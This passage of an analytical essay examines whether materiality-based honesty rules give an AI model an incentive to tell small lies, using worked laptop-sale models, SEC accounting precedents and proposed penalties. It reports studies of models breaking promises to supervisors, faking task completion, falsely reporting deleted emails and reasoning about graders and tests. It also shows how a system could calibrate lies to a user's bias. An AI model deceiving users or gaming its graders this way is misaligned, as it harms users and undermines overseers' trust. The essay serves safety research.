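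These comparisons also have weaknesses. The bonus tasks measured how committed participants were to their final decisions, but not whether the conversation had caused those decisions. And the comparisons can miss a belief that doesn't affect today's choice but affects a later one.

Even a real choice does not show how much the user lost. Salvi and colleagues tried to measure this by letting readers swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, which suggests that readers valued the promoted books about as much as other readers valued theirs. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. But the swap tests only whether a book is worth more than $1 to the reader, not how it compares with the one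 they would have picked after honest advice.

### What a trial can miss

Each user in a trial sees only one message, so the trial measures the shift in the probability of buying, not the probability that a given user's choice changes. If 31% of users buy the laptop after the honest message and 55% after message B, at least 24% would choose differently depending on the message. The true figure could be as high as 86%, if everyone who would buy after one message would not buy after the other.

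Small effects also require very large trials. To detect a difference between two purchase rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The figure 7.85 is based on the conventional values of a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

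| Rise in purchases, from a base of 30% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 180 |
| 10 points | 350 |
| 2 points | 8,400 |
| 0.1 points | 3.3 million |

Salvi and colleagues recruited about 400 people per group to detect a change of roughly 10 points. The "Sponsored" label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points in the sample, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. A result that is not statistically significant therefore does not show that a fact is immaterial.

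In the noisy model, raising the laptop buyer's belief from 30% to just over 32% raises purchases by 2 percentage points. A trial of that one false impression would need about 17,000 people, and an assistant can create countless others. Yet if a million users received the message, it would cause about 20,000 extra purchases. The false claim that a snack contains no nuts changes the choice of one user in a thousand, an effect too small for such a trial to detect in practice.

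Researchers measure beliefs partly because detecting a change in belief can take fewer people than detecting the resulting change in choice. Smith and colleagues calculated that about 130 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points on their scale. If the laptop buyer's belief rose by that much, detecting the resulting rise in purchases would take about 730 people per group.

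A company with millions of users could run larger trials, but only by misleading thousands of people on purpose. For ethical reasons, experimenters also keep the stakes low, so their results may not carry over to a choice of surgery or mortgage. Results also generalize poorly between settings. Akbulut and colleagues found different effects in finance, health and public policy, and between India and the other two countries. Effects can also change within a conversation. In the quiz, the rate at which people followed Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question. A trial with a single question would have overstated Claude's influence on someone who had learned to distrust it.

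### Simulated users and predictions about individuals

If a language model plays the user, a developer can run thousands of test conversations without the ethical problem of deceiving people. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in such conversations. When they told the tested model to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained at least one tactic, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. The simulation changed the tested model's behavior, probably because simulated users talk differently from real people.

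A more basic difficulty with using these conversations to predict choices is that the instructions for the simulated users specified how much they knew and how readily they accepted advice. An estimate of materiality made this way would reproduce an assumption about how easily people are persuaded. Simulated users would have to match real people's choices in a trial before their answers could count as evidence, and that match might not hold for a new topic.

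A third approach is to predict how a particular person will react. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after a conversation with an assistant, which in most cases had a hidden agenda. They then gave four language models, all since superseded, each person's transcript and initial belief, and had them predict the final belief. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, much better than chance, but the typical error was 20 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given almost as small an error.

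Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores barely improved the predictions. GPT-4o underestimated how much people's beliefs would change, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it. The average bias was under 3 points, but an assistant that underestimated its own influence would classify too many false impressions as immaterial.

Programs that detect manipulative language predicted changes in belief poorly. Of the nine scores that Shen and colleagues took from earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). These results all concern beliefs, and predicting a choice adds uncertainty about how the person acts on them.

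### Learning a user's bias from their actions

A system that deals with the same person many times can learn from what they do. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* models someone who gives evidence too little weight. Their belief after a message is

(1 − *α*) × prior + *α* × belief that the evidence supports,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. If *α* is 1, they use the evidence correctly, and if it is 0, they ignore it. After the honest message about the battery, such a user's belief falls from 60% toward 30%, but only by a fraction *α* of the way. They still buy the laptop if *α* is below one third. This describes one kind of user who ignores a decisive fact, and it shows how strong the evidence would have to be to change their mind.

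The paper's running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about fraud and wants them to check more orders than they would choose to. Suppose that 25% of orders are fraudulent and that a merchant checks an order only if they think the chance of fraud is at least 60%. If the merchant's *α* is 0.7, a warning must justify a 75% chance of fraud to get the order checked, because 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60%. The marketplace can achieve this by warning about every fraudulent order and one in nine legitimate ones. If the merchant gave warnings full weight, the marketplace could warn about two in nine legitimate orders, so discounting the warnings halves the false alarms this merchant receives.

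The marketplace does not know *α* and sees only whether the merchant checks each order. It loses a little if it sends slightly too few false alarms, but the merchant stops responding to all warnings if it sends slightly too many. The best approach is therefore to start with few false alarms and add more in small steps until a warning fails, then return to the last level that worked and continue in much smaller steps. Over *T* orders, the marketplace's total shortfall, compared with knowing *α* from the start, grows only in proportion to log log *T*, which rises by about a third between a thousand orders and a million. The paper proves that no method's shortfall grows more slowly in the worst case.

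A system like this would learn how much misleading information a particular user will still act on, without a survey or control group. The result assumes that the system knows the user's values, that the user's bias never changes, and that the user never chooses at random. If the user's choices were partly random, the system would learn little from one ignored warning and would have to repeat each step many times before it could tell a bias from a lapse.

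## The incentive to deceive where little effect on choice is predicted

An assistant that can estimate how much each false impression would cost a user can also pick out the ones that would cost almost nothing. If its rules punish only material falsehoods, it may gain by telling the others. The argument has four premises:

- The system gains something from the falsehood, such as the user's approval, more engagement, a commission or a higher score from its grader (the program or person that scores its answers).
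- Only material falsehoods count against it.
- The system itself predicts whether a falsehood is material.
- It tends to do what it expects to earn a reward, or what earned one in training.

If all four hold, the system will deceive users wherever it predicts little effect on their decisions, even if the prediction is wrong.

Whether a system gains from an immaterial lie depends on how it is rewarded. An assistant that earns only commission gains nothing from a lie that changes no purchases, so it would have no reason to tell the lies that a test based on changed choices counts as immaterial. If the test were based on loss, it would have a reason, because a lie that costs each buyer very little can still bring in many sales. An assistant rewarded for approval can gain even when a lie changes no purchases. A user may rate it higher for calling a laptop's battery "probably fine", even if they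 would not buy the laptop either way.

The premise about penalties holds if a falsehood must be material to count as deception, as in the FTC's definition. Small lies can still be discouraged in other ways. A user who catches one may stop trusting the assistant, and a developer can train a system to be honest whatever the stakes.

Usually, only the assistant is also there to judge a message before it is sent. Its judgment may be poor, as it was for the models that Shen and colleagues asked to predict people's beliefs. Leaving the decision to an auditor would not remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant could try to predict the auditor's verdict instead.

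The premise about rewards does not require the system to think about penalties. If graders sometimes reward small falsehoods and never penalize them, training will tend to make them more common.

### Why small distortions survive a penalty on loss

Suppose the assistant earns a commission worth 10 on each laptop it sells. Every user has stakes of 200, and a user's threshold for buying is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The evidence supports a 30% chance of a good battery, and the assistant overstates that chance by *e*, where 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

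The users who now buy by mistake have thresholds between 30% and the overstated figure, so they make up a share *e* of all users. They lose between 0 and 200*e* each, or 100*e* on average, which gives the squared-error formula again:

Loss = *e* × 100*e* = 100*e*².

Halving the distortion halves the number of changed choices and the commission, but cuts the loss to a quarter. If the developer deducts *k* for each unit of loss, the assistant's net gain is

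10*e* − 100*ke*²,

which is positive for every distortion smaller than 0.1/*k* and highest at 0.05/*k*. If the developer instead deducts an amount *c* for each changed choice, the net gain is (10 − *c*)*e*. Once *c* is above 10, no distortion pays.

| Distortion | Users whose choice changes | Commission per user | Average loss | Net gain, penalty equal to the loss | Net gain, penalty of 12 per changed choice |
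|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| 5 points | 5% | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| 10 points | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 15 points | 15% | 1.50 | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.30 |

Making the penalty on loss ten times larger reduces the most profitable distortion from 5 points to half a point, which would still sell 5,000 extra laptops in a million conversations. A cutoff works even less well. If the developer punishes only messages with an average loss above 1, the assistant can overstate the chance by 10 points and keep the whole commission without penalty, however severe the punishment is above the cutoff.

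The surviving distortions are arguably nearly harmless by the test's own standard, since the 5,000 buyers lose only 0.5 each on average. That is a fair defense of the test if the assistant estimates each loss correctly, the distortions don't add up, and nobody's trust in the assistant matters, but each of those conditions can fail.

The penalty per changed choice is also limited, because it removes the incentive only if the gain shrinks at least as fast as the distortion. Suppose users reward any upbeat answer with approval worth 0.2, however slight the exaggeration. With a penalty of 12 per changed choice, the assistant's net gain is 0.2 − 2*e*, which is positive for every distortion below 10 points. The penalty also deters small distortions only if some users have thresholds close to the warranted belief. If a worn battery would cost every user between 50 and 150, raising the belief from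 30% to 33% changes no choices, so neither penalty offsets any approval it brings.

The calculation also assumes that users choose optimally. In the noisy model of choice, raising the original user's belief from 30% to 31% adds about 0.9 percentage points to their probability of buying. The user loses about 0.35 and the assistant gains about 0.09, so a penalty equal to the user's loss would deter the assistant. For small distortions, this user's loss is proportional to the size of the distortion, because buying is clearly a mistake for them and each added point of belief makes it more likely. In a population that also includes people who buy too rarely, the extra purchases help some users and hurt others. If the two groups balance, the loss from a small distortion is again roughly proportional to its square.

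Users might also learn to allow for the exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a speaker whose penalty is lowest for telling the truth and rises faster the further a message is from it, much like the penalty on loss. In the equilibria it studies, speakers with private information at the low end still reveal it through their messages, while those at the high end send the same messages as one another. A listener who knows this pattern can therefore recover part of the truth, but a user who takes the assistant's figures at face value cannot.

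### Steps that matter only together

A system can also create a large distortion from small ones. Suppose the assistant makes five false claims about the laptop, and each raises the original user's belief by 5 points, from 30% to 55% in total. Any one claim alone would leave the user at 35%, and they would not buy the laptop. Together, the claims lead the user to buy it, at an expected loss of 40. This is the reverse of the case in which either of two lies would have been enough.

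Judging each claim by what the user believed just before it does not help. The first four claims change no choice. The fifth raises the user's belief from 50% to 55%, and they buy. But buying and skipping are equally good at a belief of 50%, so the loss calculated from that belief is zero. All five claims pass, and the loss of 40 is not counted against any of them.

The same thing happens when an assistant averages over users. With evenly spread thresholds, one 5-point distortion causes a loss of 0.25, so five of them judged separately appear to cause a loss of 1.25, but the full 25-point distortion causes a loss of 6.25. Splitting a distortion into *n* equal parts and judging each from the warranted belief divides the measured loss by *n*. Counts of changed choices do add up correctly in this population, since five shifts of 5% make 25%, but for the original user, counting them also misses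 the effect of the five claims.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Even if a system's predictions are unbiased, the lowest one tends to be too low, so a system that acts on it will usually underestimate the effect. Suppose an assistant considers 20 ways of wording a false claim, each of which would cause a loss of 10. Its estimates of the loss have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. If it picks the wording with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.7.

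| Wordings considered | Average of the lowest estimate | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 100 | −2.5 | 10 |

With a cutoff of 2, a single wording would pass by mistake about 5% of the time, but with 20 wordings to choose from, at least one would pass about 68% of the time. An assistant can cause this without intending to, just by looking for a message that serves its goal and passes the test. Training can have the same effect by reinforcing whatever passed.

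The effect is weaker if the errors have a common source. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.75, for example because the assistant misjudges how much this user cares about batteries, the lowest of 20 estimates is about 5.3 on average. But trying other wordings or averaging the estimates would not reveal the shared error.

### Losses that the system never observes

A system could correct its estimates if it learned how much its falsehoods harmed users, but complaints can understate that harm. Suppose an assistant sends message B to many people like the original user. They all buy, and 70% of them get a worn battery. If one in ten of the people with worn batteries complains, and the assistant assumes that everyone else got a good battery, it will calculate an average gain of 93 − 7 = 86 per user, when users actually lose 40 on average. If it wrongly dissuades people from buying good laptops,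 it may receive no complaints.

An assistant that underestimates the loss from a falsehood deceives the user, while one that overestimates it tells the truth and leaves the user no worse off. The errors that affect users are therefore mostly underestimates, which the assistant seldom learns about.

Test conversations raise a further problem, because if the user is a simulation, nobody buys a laptop and no falsehood can cause a loss. An assistant that is 95% sure it is in a test would therefore predict a loss of only 5% × 40 = 2 from message B, but if the user is real, that person's expected loss is 40.

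Models sometimes reason about whether they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, quotes one model that decided to follow users' preferences because it thought graders would reward that, and another that treated a stated grader preference as a trap. The researchers picked these transcripts as striking examples, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how often. They also show that suspicion can push a system toward good behavior. A system that suspects a test may predict that deception would harm no one, but it may also expect someone to check its answer. To keep the system from using the predicted lack of harm as an excuse to deceive, a specification can require it to calculate materiality as if the user were real.

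### A reputation for honesty on small matters

An older economic model suggests the opposite pattern of lies. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by reliably giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that reputation to deceive. An adviser who plans to do this has reason to be honest while little is at stake and to save the deception for when the stakes are high.

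The two incentives can exist in the same system. If users remember small lies, telling one puts later gains at risk, which weakens the incentive created by a materiality test. Reputation gives little protection if users rarely notice small lies or start each conversation afresh. An auditor would need to check both small and important claims to catch lies that exploit the materiality test and advisers that are honest about small matters so that they can later deceive users about important ones.

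People often start with small stakes when they deal with partners they doubt. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) works out when this is best. In its model, the person receiving advice has a hidden bias, and the adviser stops giving information once that bias shows. By behaving well today, the biased party gives up *b*² times today's stakes, where *b* is the size of the bias, and preserves information worth a quarter of tomorrow's stakes. These amounts are equal when stakes grow by a factor of 4*b*² with each decision, so the stakes rise whenever *b* is above one half. With a bias of 1 and three decisions, about 5% of the total stakes go to the first decision, 19% to the second and 76% to the third.

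A user might similarly try out an assistant on small questions before relying on it for large ones. A rule that permits immaterial lies makes this trial less informative, because even a system that is honest about everything important may lie about small things. A user who catches an assistant in a small lie then learns little about how it will behave when more is at stake.

### Small misstatements in company accounts

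Financial reporting has already had this problem. One of accountants' long-standing rules of thumb treated errors below 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing companies that "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as immaterial. According to the Journal of Accountancy (1999), one of the more widespread abuses was using such errors to smooth earnings, which gave a false impression of stability.

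The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). In its main example, managers and an auditor find errors that overstate net income by 4%, and conclude that these are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The staff accepts a percentage test as a first step but not as the whole analysis. A small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keep a company within the terms of a loan or trigger a bonus for its managers. Someone's decision may depend on any of these thresholds, so a small error matters if it crosses one, as when a laptop buyer's belief moves from 49% to 51%.

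The SEC staff also treat intent as evidence of materiality. Intent does not make a misstatement material, but managers who deliberately adjust earnings presumably believe the adjustment will matter to investors. Likewise, if an assistant consistently rounds in the direction that sells laptops, the rounding probably affects sales. This inference is weaker if the assistant gains approval rather than sales, since an exaggeration can please users without changing what they do. The staff add that investors would presumably care about a practice that let management misstate all earnings figures within a margin it chose. A policy of telling small lies can therefore be material even if no single lie is.

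The staff also say in the bulletin that a company may not make intentional misstatements, even if they are immaterial both individually and in total, because such misstatements are unlawful in certain circumstances. US securities law separately requires companies to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", whether or not an error would matter to investors. To judge what is reasonable, the staff consider how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Records with clerical slips made in the normal course of business usually meet this standard, but records with deliberate errors that senior managers direct to manage earnings almost never do. The bulletin gives the staff's views and does not have the force of a rule.

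The economists Mark Bagnoli, Thomas Godwin and Susan Watts summarize their model of how managers respond to different definitions of materiality in Duke University's *On the Real Effects of Changes in Definitions of Materiality* (2022). In the model, a manager weighs trading profits and future pay against the expected cost of being caught in a material misstatement. Managers misreport more when the threshold is looser and less when it is more uncertain. The economists interpret the Supreme Court's definition as having the loosest threshold and the least uncertainty of those they compare, so they conclude that it allows the most material misreporting.

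The laptop example shows why uncertainty about the limit can help. If the assistant knows that a distortion of up to 10 points is allowed, it will distort by 10 points, and no penalty for exceeding the limit will prevent that. If the limit is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, each extra point of distortion adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a penalty. Each point also earns 0.1 in commission, so any penalty above 2 makes every distortion unprofitable. This works only if the limit might be close to zero. If it is somewhere between 5 and 15 points, the assistant can still distort by 5 points without risking a penalty.

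This result is a problem for anyone who wants an exact test, because a published formula with a fixed threshold removes the uncertainty. It gives some support to the advisory committee's refusal to reduce materiality to a number, though for a different reason from the committee's. But if the test is too vague for a system to determine what is allowed, the system may fill its answers with caveats.

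Materiality can also be circular. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, observes that withheld information is material if disclosing it would have changed a company's share price enough. But the price depends on the damages investors expect to receive if the company is caught, and those damages depend on whether the information was material. Dye solves for prices and disclosure policies that are consistent with each other.

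Conversations have a similar loop, because the effect of a false claim depends on how much the user trusts the assistant. Suppose a user who starts at 30% has learned to give the assistant's claims only half weight. If the assistant falsely puts the chance of a good battery at 65%, the user's belief rises to 47.5%, and they still skip the laptop. The lie is immaterial because the user distrusts the assistant. But if another laptop has a 65% chance of a good battery, an honest report also leaves the user at 47.5%, and they miss a purchase worth 30 on average. Testing one falsehood at a time leaves out that loss, and more falsehoods count as immaterial as trust falls.

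Suspicion has one useful effect in Dye's model. Raising a low materiality threshold leads companies to withhold more, but raising an already high one leads them to disclose more, because investors assume the worst about companies that stay silent. However, an assistant can distort its answers, which the model does not allow companies to do, so suspicious users would not necessarily get the truth from it.

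### Evidence from recent models

Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks earns a reward. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI systems behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

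Researchers tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
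| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference in a second test, which involved falsifying regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues found that training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on software tests increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points when the model chose between equally good coding styles.

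These results support the premise that a system's honesty may depend on its rewards, but they come from one training run of an older model and mostly from short coding tasks. They also do not test the incentive itself, since the documents never described a grader that ignores falsehoods with little effect, and the researchers did not vary how much harm the falsehood would do. Researchers could use the same method to teach one copy of the model that the grader punishes every falsehood, and another that it punishes only those that would change a user's decision, then test both copies with falsehoods that would do different amounts of harm. If the incentive is real, the second copy should lie more than the first, but mainly where little is at stake.

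*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether agents mislead the people they work for. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An automated auditor compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. The share of runs the auditor judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%.

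In one task, a user wanted an agent to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent explained the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, sent it and reported success. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. An agent can therefore score higher by deceiving the user when the score does not depend on honesty.

But this falsehood mattered, since a friend with a fake label cannot return anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise reported that it had deleted all the emails a user wanted gone when it had deleted none. A system that lied only where it expected little effect would have told neither lie. Zhang and colleagues also instructed their auditor to count only reports that materially mislead the user, so the benchmark leaves out the small falsehoods that a materiality test would encourage. A developer who trained a model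 to score well on the benchmark would be applying a materiality test.

### A penalty for every falsehood

A developer can remove the free zone by attaching a fixed penalty to every falsehood and using materiality only to decide how much to add. With a commission of 10 and an added penalty equal to the loss, the assistant's best distortion is 5 points, for a net gain of 0.25. Any fixed penalty above 0.25 therefore makes honesty the better choice for the assistant. If an upbeat answer also earns approval worth 0.2, the fixed penalty must exceed 0.45.

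The added penalty is still necessary. With only a fixed penalty of 0.3, an assistant that lied at all might as well claim that the battery is certainly good, which would earn it 7 in commission. Both penalties have to be larger if auditors catch only some falsehoods. If they catch one in fifty, the fixed penalty has to be above 12.5 instead of 0.25.

A precedent in economic theory is Eilat and Neeman's *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (2023), in which a sender deceives a receiver if the message induces a different belief from the one it should have induced in the actual state. A penalty based on this definition would cover misleading omissions as well as false sentences, and would not depend on what the receiver does next.

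The main objection is that a penalty for every falsehood would also punish rounding and simplification. A developer could allow a tolerance of, say, half a percentage point, but an assistant could then bias its estimates in the profitable direction within that tolerance. Accountants distinguish ordinary errors from managed ones, and a developer could do the same by checking the direction of the assistant's errors. Suppose an auditor can read the assistant's evidence and compares 1,000 stated probabilities with the ones the evidence supports. Honest rounding to the nearest whole percent produces errors between −0.5 and +0.5 points, and their average will usually be within 0.02 points of zero. An average bias of 0.1 points toward selling would therefore be easy to detect, whereas detecting the extra purchases in a trial would require millions of users.

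Auditors might also look for signs of falsehood in a model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a second model and trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activity. The classifier caught 57% of the runs containing an outright false claim when set to flag 2% of harmless turns, but only 19% when set to flag 1%. It doesn't need to predict the effect on a user, though its training labels came from an auditor that counted only material deception.

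### Estimates from outside

A separate model, rather than the assistant, could estimate the loss. If its errors are independent of the assistant's, a fresh estimate of the chosen wording averages the true 10, not 0.7. This advantage disappears if the assistant can submit 20 wordings to the outside estimator and send the one with the lowest score. The estimator should therefore score only messages that the assistant has already sent, or at least record every attempt. The two models' errors may also not be independent if they were trained on similar data.

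Outside estimation corrects the estimates of how much a falsehood changes the user's choice, but the system is still rewarded for immaterial falsehoods. A system that follows its grader as closely as the late version of o3 might learn what the estimator tends to overlook, so outside estimates are better for setting the added penalty than for deciding whether a falsehood counts.

### Keeping a running total

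An auditor can deal with small steps by adding them up. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. In the fifth year, the "rollover" method counts only the $20 added that year, while the "iron curtain" method counts the full $100 on the balance sheet. Companies that relied on rollover could let an error build up until correcting it would have distorted a year's income, and some concluded that they should never correct it. The SEC staff want companies to use both methods and adjust their accounts if either shows a material error.

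An auditor of an assistant could also use both figures. For the fifth false claim about the laptop, the rollover figure is 5 points of belief and no loss, while the iron curtain figure is 25 points and a loss of 40. An auditor using both would catch the sequence by the time it changes the user's decision. With a fixed penalty for any falsehood, the auditor could act on the first claim.

The iron curtain method also has a weakness. If the company corrects the whole $100 in the fifth year, it misstates that year's expenses by $80, because that much of the correction belongs to earlier years. The SEC staff say that if the $80 is material, the company should correct the earlier accounts. Similarly, when an assistant corrects itself, the user ends up with an accurate belief but may already have bought the laptop. The assistant should therefore say which of its earlier statements were wrong, so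 that the user can reconsider any decisions based on them.

One error should also not cancel another in the total. Suppose the assistant raises the user's belief to 55% and also invents a delivery charge of 50. Buying looks worth 10 − 50 = −40, the same as after the honest message, and the user skips the laptop. But the user now holds two false beliefs and will buy if they learn that delivery is free. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* deals with a company that overstates its revenues and its expenses by the same amount. Its earnings are correct, but its accounts are materially misstated if the revenue error is material. Under the bulletin, companies assess each error separately before adding them up.

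To keep a running total, the auditor must know what the assistant has told a user across all their conversations. Storing what the assistant said and the evidence it had is less intrusive than recording the user's values and finances, but the user's questions can reveal just as much. If the developer deletes old conversations to protect privacy, the total restarts from zero.
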